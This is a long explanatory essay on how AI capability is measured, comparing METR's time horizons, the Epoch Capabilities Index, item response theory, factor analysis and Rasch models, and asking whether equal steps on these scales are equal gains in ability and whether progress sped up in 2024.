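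Success fell slightly as human time increased. If a task had the average success rate of 60%, one that took ten times longer would have a rate of about 53%. On a typical METR curve, the rate would fall from 60% to 17%. In about half of the job families, such as management or legal work, success fell detectably as tasks got longer. In the rest, Mertens and colleagues found no detectable relationship.

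When the curve is this flat, a time horizon means very little. Mertens and colleagues fitted separate curves for different standards of work. Their curve reaches 50% success at about 100 hours of human work if the response only has to be minimally sufficient, but at less than three hours if it has to match an average worker's. The models are the same, and their overall success rate differs by only about ten percentage points between the two standards.

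This result does not clearly refute METR. The human times come from workers' reports, and errors in them would make the curve look flatter than it is. The study also left out tasks for which GPT-4 predicted little benefit from AI, and it evaluated written responses, which may not require the long sequences of actions in METR's tasks. Still, the contrast is too large to ignore, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship between task length and success does not carry over from one kind of job to another.

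They also suggest that the slope indicates how many steps in a task depend on earlier ones. METR's explanation for the videos is similar, as is Rein's idea that task length is a proxy for the number of actions. If these explanations are right, human time predicts what is hard for machines when the extra hours consist of further steps that the agent must get right in order, as in debugging. It predicts much less when the extra hours go into reading more material or writing a longer document. This would explain why the anchor works better for software than for office work, but nobody has checked by counting the dependent steps in a large set of tasks.

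Human time can also track what is hard for machines in a field close to software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) obtained usable horizons for problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming. It describes them as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks, not as universal constants.

Human time is therefore most reliable as a measure of difficulty for machines on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer between half an hour and about a day. Even on these tasks, an agent's time horizon could change by a factor of two or more depending on which people are timed. The owner of the broken calendar could reasonably use time horizons to compare two agents for a three-hour repair, but they would be little help in deciding which agent to trust with a report that takes a person just as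 long.

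## A common ability inferred from many benchmarks

We can estimate how hard a task is by timing people on it or by looking at which agents fail it. If agents that do well on most tests fail a certain task, the task is probably hard, and an agent that passes it is probably capable. Each estimate depends on the other, but with enough results a computer can work out both together. Using agents' results requires no human times, so this method can include kinds of work in which human time predicts little.

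The method comes from exams and psychological tests. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of mathematical models that relate an unobservable trait, such as knowledge or stress, to observable answers. The trait is called a latent ability when it concerns what someone can do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* recommends using these models for AI because, unlike an average score, they separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test.

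### From scores to capability

The best-known index of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI launched in 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out its formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The score is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with capability.

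*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of such indexes, works through an example with α = 1. A model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(2) = 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, since σ(−1) = 0.27. The two models are 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

A steep benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. With α = 1, a model has to gain 4.4 units of ability to raise its score from 10% to 90%, but with α = 4 it needs only 1.1. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains how the choice of questions produces this trade-off between range and precision. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but very little elsewhere. A thousand questions ranging from easy to hard cover more models, but the results are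 noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

METR's formula for the time horizon has the same form as Epoch's. Since log₂(h / t) equals log₂ h − log₂ t, the logarithm of an agent's horizon takes the place of C, and the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task takes the place of D. METR bases difficulty on those human times, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' scores. METR also fits a separate slope for each agent, while Epoch fits one for each benchmark.

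### Joining benchmarks together

Benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so an old model and a new one have often not been tested on any of the same benchmarks. They can still be compared through other models that were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one. In this invented example, α is 1 for both benchmarks and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0.

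| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Inferred capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 88% | 5 |

The middle model's score of 88% puts its capability at 2. It scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark 1 unit above the model, at 3. The new model is 2 units above the hard benchmark, at 5. It is therefore 5 units above the old model, although no test compared them directly.

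The comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If the hard benchmark included pictures and the middle model was poor at reading them, so that it scored 12% instead of 27%, the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 4 and the new model's estimated capability would be 6. Such accidents matter less when there are more models in the middle. With real data, the slopes are also unknown and no set of values fits every score exactly, so the computer searches for the values that minimize the total squared error.

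The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves each difference, and so each predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI then rescaled the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ratio between two models' scores doesn't measure their relative ability, because it depends on the scale chosen. GPT-5's number was between 1.3 and 1.5 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and is 1.15 times on the second.

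A number such as 150 can therefore be interpreted only through the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as reference points. For example, o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This helps people who have used both models, but they admit that it gives little idea of what a model two such jumps beyond GPT-5 could do. Epoch also converts each index value into a model's expected score on each benchmark, which is more concrete but still describes performance on tests.

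### How much data there is

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores possible. The average model had between seven and eight scores. Epoch AI reports that by mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks and that a model needs results on at least four of them to be included. Some are old benchmarks that leading models have mastered but that are still needed to place old models. Coverage of small models is patchier because Epoch gives priority to testing the leading ones, a staff member explained in a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

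Data are also sparse at the top of the scale, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks. Scores near zero show that a benchmark is hard but don't show how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

Individual scores are correspondingly uncertain. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133 to 138. Those 5 points equal about four months of progress at the rate the best score has risen since September 2024, which is about 14 points a year. A score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which had 169 in November 2026.

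On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That month Epoch also switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which gives a range of plausible capabilities for each model and therefore a probability that one model is more capable than another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026) presents this direct comparison of models as one of the method's main benefits. Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities are more useful than a ranking alone, which would place Astra above both models without showing that its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 was much less certain. They still depend on the assumption that "more capable" refers to a single quantity.

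### Single tasks instead of averages

Ordinary item response theory was made for individual questions, each passed or failed, but the ECI uses average scores because many benchmarks publish only those. METR's data are closer to what the theory requires because they record every run of every agent on every task. Nguyen and Fithian calculated their ability scores from these runs, and the scores nearly matched METR's horizons. Agents therefore rank in much the same order whether task difficulty is judged by how long people take or by the agents' own failures.

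*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using item response theory, finds that METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which agents are estimated to succeed 80% of the time, are about ten times too long. If that is right, someone who needs a dependable agent would have to give it much shorter tasks than METR's figures suggest. METR's curve describes the typical task at each length and leaves out how much difficulty varies among tasks of that length. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical four-hour task. Its chance falls to 35% on a four-hour task that is 2 units harder on the log-odds scale, and rises only to 97% on one that is 2 units easier. The average of those two is 66%, so the agent would need shorter tasks to succeed on 80% of a mixed batch.

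The horizons and the ECI also agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had tested, then checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software repairs much like the calendar's, predicted horizons less accurately than assigning every model the average horizon.

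This agreement supports the idea of a common ability, but less strongly than the 85% figure suggests. Nearly everything about AI models improved during these years, and two measures that both rise steadily will be strongly correlated even if they measure different things. A harder test would be to check whether, among models released in the same month, those with a higher index also have a longer horizon.

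METR itself no longer relies on time horizons alone. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues models a further measure, MCI, alongside them.

### Is there one ability?

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true and that they chose the assumption for simplicity. Factor analysis can help judge whether it is close enough to the truth, by looking for a few hidden quantities that could account for a large table of correlated scores. Psychologists have used this method on human test results for more than a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the quantity that summarises this tendency is called *g*, for general intelligence.

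Early studies of language models found something similar. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance, a standard measure of how much scores differ. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores and three explained about 97%. But *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) looked at 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (roughly, predicting text) described them better as three factors than a single factor did.

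All three studies examined question-answering models from before agents were widespread. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI later analysed nearly the same data that the ECI uses, including results on agent tasks such as software repair. According to Ho and colleagues, two components explained most of the variance in these data. One was close to the ECI, and Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

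The errors in the ECI's predictions follow the same pattern. The formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in real scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise their models for different things.

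Epoch now calculates separate mathematics and software engineering indexes on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, by the researcher who manages the ECI, reports that Claude models systematically do better at software than their general scores suggest. Lee's figures show that this difference can reverse how models rank.

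| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

Astra was 2 points ahead overall but 3 points behind on software, so the owner of the faulty calendar would have chosen the wrong model if she had looked only at the general index. She could still have used the general index to rule out weak models, since a model 30 points lower is very unlikely to be better at software than either of these.

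### Why correlations do not prove a single cause

A general factor can appear in test results even when no general ability exists, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. So even if one factor explained 95% of the differences between models, this would not prove that they have one general ability. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills that vary equally between agents, and each test score is the sum of six of them. Any two tests must then share at least two skills, so their correlation will be at least 2/6, or 0.33. Factor analysis of these scores will produce a large common factor that reflects only the overlap between tests.

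This description fits agents quite well. Repairing a program, booking a trip and reconciling accounts all require an agent to follow instructions, read tool output correctly and notice mistakes. These could be separate skills that happen to be useful for nearly every task.

The scores could also be correlated because companies improve many abilities at once. A company that builds a new model usually has more computing power, more data and better training methods than it had for the previous one, and it uses them to improve mathematics, programming and vision in the same release. If it stopped working on vision, the correlation would weaken. The cause matters for prediction because an improvement in one underlying ability would carry over to tasks that nobody had trained for, while separate improvements might not.

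The share of variation that a common factor explains depends on which models are included. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark depends on its general level and on whether it leans towards software or mathematics. Among all models since 2019, general levels might have a variance of 100 and the lean a variance of 4, so the general level explains 100/104, or 96%. Among the dozen best models of one month, general levels might have a variance of only 4. If the variance of the lean is still 4, the general level explains only half. So a factor that explains most of the variation among models since 2019 may be of little help in choosing between two current products. The number of models can also be misleading, because a leaderboard with a thousand entries may contain much less independent evidence if most are modified copies of the same few models.

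The choice of benchmarks also affects what the ECI measures, even though its designers do not set a weight for each one by hand. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, which would roughly double its influence on the index without adding any information about the models. They consider their collection diverse but probably tilted towards mathematics and reasoning. If it contained as many tests of web forms and travel booking as it does of mathematics, "general capability" would be closer to skill at routine online tasks.

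Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. The last condition means that new tests are chosen because they separate current models from one another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that models and benchmarks therefore develop together, so a trend in the index reflects both. Companies can also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models are behind the leading closed models.

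The common factor is still useful. It has predicted most benchmark scores well, and it can do so without a correct account of what causes them. It is also a good summary of how models have differed so far, though that could change if developers started to specialise.

### Profiles instead of one number

A profile scores different abilities separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) starts by rating the tasks, using 18 rubrics written for the paper. Each rubric describes one kind of demand that a question can make, such as the amount of reasoning or the knowledge of a particular field. Its levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with a description and examples for each. A language model rates every question on all 18 rubrics. Because written descriptions define the levels, adding a stronger model or a harder benchmark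 does not change what level 3 means. On the ECI, by contrast, the score of each model or benchmark is relative to the others in the collection.

Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. This method produces a profile of each model and each benchmark. The benchmark profiles sometimes show that a benchmark requires something other than what its name suggests. For example, a reasoning test may depend mainly on specialised knowledge.

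The two profiles together can predict whether a model will succeed on a question it has not seen. For example, if the calendar repair needs level 4 reasoning and level 3 knowledge of software, an agent with 5 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge may fail because it doesn't know how time zones are stored, while an agent with 3.5 for both may make a mistake in the logic of the repair. The two agents have the same average ability, so their averages would not show this difference. Microsoft, which took part in the research, reported that such predictions were about 88% accurate for models including GPT-4o. That accuracy should be compared with a baseline, since always predicting success for a model that passes 75% of questions would be right 75% of the time. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with predictors trained directly on the text of the questions, and their method did better, especially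 on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

These predictions concern single questions. An agent's task is a long sequence of actions in which the demands change with every step, and one early mistake can make the rest harder. A rating of the opening instruction may miss most of this. The attempt to explain METR's results from graded properties of its tasks failed, which is discouraging, though those properties were different.

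Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress towards AGI divides general intelligence into cognitive faculties rather than types of demand. Its first author also led the 2023 study that found three factors. Presgraves summarises the framework as ten faculties, including perception, memory and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). He objects that a system could have all ten and never use them without being told to, but this objection concerns self-direction, which is his subject, rather than competence.

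A profile of eighteen abilities, or ten, often leaves open which of two agents is better, because one will rarely score higher on every ability. Profiles are most useful to someone who already knows what a job demands. A buyer with a varied and unpredictable workload has to combine the scores somehow, so she still has to choose how to weight them. She could use weights from factor analysis, but those reflect how existing models differ rather than what her work requires.

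### Decisions that need a single summary

Some decisions have only two outcomes, however many abilities are involved, such as whether to release a model or whether a rule applies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on dangerous capabilities, concerns "overall capabilities progress". Anthropic meets the threshold when that progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing the research. If a profile gave ten different rates of progress, someone would have to combine them to decide whether the overall rate had doubled.

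In November 2026 METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index, had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy that it already had.

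An index lets people argue this with numbers, but it can't be as precise as the rule seems to require. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their index could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. It usually detected a real doubling within two or three months if the data were not too noisy. When progress had not accelerated, it still gave a false positive in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further. On real data, the same procedure found a 1.95-fold speedup in spring 2024, just short of the twofold change it was set to detect.

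Comparing rates also requires every point on the index to represent the same gain in ability, which a correct ranking of models does not guarantee. If points near the top represented smaller gains than points lower down, scores could rise twice as fast while ability grew at the same pace as before.

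## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains in ability

Methods of judging teachers by their pupils' progress work only if a rise from 15 to 20 points represents the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30, as Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*. Otherwise one teacher may look better than another only because her pupils started where points are easier to gain.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI has equal steps in this sense. His essay, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, reasons as follows:

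1. Claims about the speed of progress, its acceleration or the size of a leap need a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability.
2. Every current measure gets its steps either from a modelling choice or from a proxy, such as human working time, whose exact relation to ability nobody knows.
3. Such claims are therefore not established as claims about ability, even if the scores behind them are accurate.

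Equal steps matter because a scale that only ranks agents can't show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose an index reads 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps every model in the same order, but the yearly gains now grow from 3 to 5 to 7. Taking logarithms instead would make progress seem to slow down. A few comparisons hold on any scale that keeps the same order. For example, if two companies' agents start the year level and one finishes ahead, that company made more progress. But measuring acceleration means comparing gains over different parts of the scale, and the order of the scores doesn't show which gain is larger.

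A score can mislead because it may not be proportional to the skill the test measures, or because that skill may not be proportional to the ability people care about. In Lewis's example, someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is about twice as fast, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to running speed. Rankings are usually still correct despite both problems. For example, faster footballers are still somewhat better on average.

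### How an assumed curve sets the steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped logistic curve to relate a model's score on a benchmark to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The curve's shape determines how much capability each extra percentage point represents.

Suppose successive models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, each gain corresponds to about 2 units of ability. On a straight line, the first gain would be nearly four times as large as the second. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, with the line cut off at 0% and 100%. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, so the data gave almost no reason to prefer either.

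Lewis accepts that the choice of curve changes only the finer detail of the index. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking, so a graph of ranks over time looks much the same. But ranks are a poor measure of the speed of progress, so this similarity is not reassuring. A company that releases an improvement as one large upgrade raises the top rank by 1, while releasing the same improvement in 100 small instalments raises it by 100.

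He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks' curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. A rapid rise in scores could mean that models improved quickly, or that the benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. The index can separate these explanations only by relying on the assumed shape. Mokken scaling assumes less, mainly that success rises with ability, but it ranks models without measuring the gaps between them.

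### What the Rasch model gains and costs

The Rasch model, which dates from 1960, makes a stronger assumption instead. It gives every question the same slope:

odds of success = e^(ability − difficulty)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. One extra unit of ability multiplies them by e, about 2.7, on every question. That would raise an agent's chance of success from 50% to 73% on one task and from 10% to 23% on a harder one. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with an opponent in place of the question. In Epoch's formula, by contrast, one unit multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2.

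Equal slopes also make scoring simpler. Under the Rasch model, a test-taker's score is the number of correct answers. When slopes vary, the score also depends on the model's estimates of them, as *Promoting the Rasch Model* points out.

The Rasch model requires tasks with equal slopes, and those in AI benchmarks do not have them, so someone would have to discard or redesign the tasks that don't fit. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2012) showed that using the model on unsuitable data can compress the lower end of the scale, though the distortions had only small effects in its simulations of how people use educational tests. Lewis adds that even perfectly chosen tasks would yield only a scale of success at benchmark questions. Doubling the odds of answering a mathematics question correctly need not mean doubling mathematical ability.

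METR's formula for the time horizon is close to Rasch's, but it gives each agent its own slope. When METR compared methods, a single slope shared by all agents best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. With a shared slope of 0.6 per doubling, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by 1.8. A doubling would then mean the same gain in ability anywhere on the scale if each doubling of human time added the same difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it does not for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

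### Does ability come in quantities at all?

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, made a more basic objection to mental testing in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000). He charged that psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, assume that abilities are quantities, have never seriously tested this assumption, and ignore this failure.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, explains that levels of a quantity can be added as well as ordered. For example, a five-metre rod is as long as a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod placed end to end. Nobody knows what adding one level of ability to another would mean. Psychological theories sometimes explain why one problem is harder than another, but not what would make it require exactly twice as much ability as the other.

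He also found that item response models depend on error to get their intervals. On a test with no luck or distraction, every agent would always pass tasks up to its level and always fail harder ones. The results would put agents and tasks in order but would not show the size of the gaps between them. The model can estimate those gaps only when results are erratic, and the estimates depend on an assumed distribution of errors. In most sciences, removing error makes measurements more precise, but here it would make the intervals impossible to estimate.

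In 83% of cases in METR's data, an agent either succeeds on every run of a task or fails on every run. Much of the gradual decline in its success curve therefore comes from differences between tasks of the same length. If METR had chosen tasks of more uniform difficulty at each length, the curves would be steeper. Doubling the horizon would then multiply the odds of success by more than 1.8, even though the agents were the same.

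Lewis suggests a partial answer to Michell. Success may depend on chance even under perfect conditions, and the variation in results would then be information about ability and not just error. An agent that repairs a fault in 70% of attempts differs from one that repairs it in 40%, and a test that recorded only "can" or "cannot" would not show this difference.

The psychometricians Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) also reply to Michell in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They concede that his charge may hold for older methods that add up scores, but argue that it does not hold for item response models, which researchers routinely test against data and often reject. These tests check the assumption that ability is a quantity together with other assumptions, such as the shape of the item response curve, but scientists can rarely test any hypothesis in isolation.

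In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) argues that a model's good fit to test data is weak evidence that the ability is a quantity. Test designers often drop the questions that fit badly, and abilities that can only be ranked can also produce data that fit well. The textbooks he examined attribute a model's failure to other assumptions and never discuss whether the ability is a quantity.

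He prefers tests from the theory of conjoint measurement, which look for patterns that order alone does not guarantee. The best known is double cancellation. In this invented example, three agents attempt three tasks many times:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 45% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 35% | 20% |

A beats B and B beats C on every task, and every agent finds task 1 easiest and task 3 hardest, so the order of agents and tasks is consistent. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, A's lead over B must be larger than the step in difficulty from task 1 to task 2, because A does better on task 2 than B does on task 1. Likewise, B's lead over C must be larger than the step from task 2 to task 3, because B does better on task 3 than C does on task 2. Together, these mean that A's lead over C must be larger than the step from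 task 1 to task 3, so A should do better on task 3 than C does on task 1. But A scores 45% and C scores 60%, so no set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table, whatever the shape of the shared curve.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard this test as a useful check but not as a definition of measurement. They describe the Rasch model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error. They also argue that an ability could be a real quantity and still fail the test. For instance, the cleverest people might get a question wrong because they look for a more complicated answer than the examiner intended.

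They are right that failing the test would not prove that ability can only be ranked. But Michell is right that fitting a curve does not prove that ability can be measured in equal units. He would excuse researchers who openly say they are assuming it can and leave the testing for later. According to Lewis, Epoch goes further in its FAQ and treats its index as linear in capability.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

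Lewis's most striking example is the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, to its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. (METR's January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the correction to its curve-fitting.) The table counts doublings from the two-second horizon that starts METR's series in 2019, according to Globaia's summary.

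| Reading | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gain | Gain compared with all earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 719 | 426 | 1.5 times as large |
| Doublings since 2019 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 1.3 | One tenth as large |

If ability rises in proportion to the minutes in a model's time horizon, one upgrade added more ability than the entire history of AI before it, which Lewis considers absurd. This result doesn't depend on Opus 4.6, whose horizon is very uncertain, because in any series that keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. If ability is proportional to minutes, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is also about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

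METR's results cannot show which reading is right, because both predict the same success rates. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends on the ratio of the agent's horizon to the task's length, and that ratio is the same whether the horizon is recorded as 719 minutes or as 14.4 doublings. The share of METR's tasks that an agent completes gives a third reading. That share rises by about six percentage points with each doubling, so 1.3 doublings correspond to roughly eight more tasks in every hundred.

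Lewis suggests a reason to prefer doublings. Each step up in difficulty may multiply the time people need, rather than add a fixed amount to it. He could answer a times-table question almost at once, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer one from a doctoral mathematics exam. A doctoral student would need far less time for the exam question, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, agents' ability could be rising steadily while their horizons grow exponentially.

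Studies of test-takers offer some support for using a logarithmic scale. On such a scale, their completion times are usually spread evenly around the middle, and more able people tend to be faster by a constant factor. These findings show that logarithms describe human times well, but not that every doubling is an equal step in difficulty, because the models in these studies assume that relation. For machines, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is evidence against it.

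If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of a task, doubling its horizon means halving that chance. On that assumption, the 1.3 doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 mean that Opus 4.6 made fatal mistakes 59% less often. It is still unclear whether cutting mistakes from 2% to 1% is as large a gain in ability as cutting them from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the steps compare. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a number for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing that number from 0.92 (each doubling is slightly easier) to 1 (all are equally hard) moved the predicted date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that there is little data on how growth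 will depart from a steady exponential.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion by fitting four growth curves to METR's early 2026 data. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The steady exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032, one of the accelerating curves reached it in late 2029, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it.

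### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best score on Epoch's index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90%, and reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

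Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. For the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, described the results best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test named WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

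Epoch took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before it looked for acceleration. On that scale, steady doubling is a straight line, and only faster doubling counts as acceleration. In minutes, steady doubling would already count, so whether progress is accelerating depends on which steps are treated as equal.

Lewis offers a different explanation for the bend in 2024. METR's suite combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones, and agents' scores should differ more on the longer ones. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, it gains only one percentage point on single-step tasks, but its chance of completing 50 steps in a row rises from 36% to 61%. An agent that improved at a constant rate would therefore gain slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones. Lewis finds that scores start rising faster at about 25%, where the short tasks end and the longer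 ones begin.

Epoch's index also combines different kinds of test. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. More of the newer ones test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The absence of acceleration on WeirdML fits Lewis's explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentler slope. It also fits Epoch's explanation, because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

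Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The formula estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it, so steeper benchmarks distort the index only if those estimates are wrong. Epoch's procedure slightly favours gentle slopes, and when Lewis turned this preference off, the newer benchmarks came out about twice as steep as the older ones. If that figure is correct, the index overstates gains on newer benchmarks by about a third relative to older ones, well short of 90%.

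The shift towards reasoning tests could explain more of the acceleration, but that would mean models really did start improving faster at reasoning. Epoch AI warns that its evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check the answers. Progress in those fields has probably sped up, but it is still unknown whether progress in general ability has too.

The same doubt applies to METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index has nearly doubled in speed, because that index is, according to Globaia, a version of Epoch's.

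### Hours, money and order

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the same forum, makes a similar complaint about benchmark scores but objects less to measures with natural units, such as time horizons and agents' profits. Hours and dollars have equal steps and a true zero. A 719-minute task takes 2.5 times as long as a 293-minute one, and a contractor who charges by the hour would charge 2.5 times as much. It is therefore meaningful to say that the tasks an agent can complete with a 50% success rate have become 2.5 times as long, but it does not follow that the agent is 2.5 times as able.

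The agent is also not necessarily 2.5 times as useful. Lewis notes that while horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a 20% gain, with many caveats. He considers money the least bad measure, because people care about it directly. But measuring a trend in money does not make it safe to extrapolate. A commenter on his essay pointed out that Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years if its current trend continued.

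People used thermometers long before they could show that the degrees were equal, which is some encouragement for measuring AI. Lewis is less hopeful. Mercury and alcohol both expand almost in proportion to temperature, so early thermometers disagreed only slightly. By contrast, Epoch's index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's horizons rise exponentially. AI also has few outside reference points like the freezing point of water.

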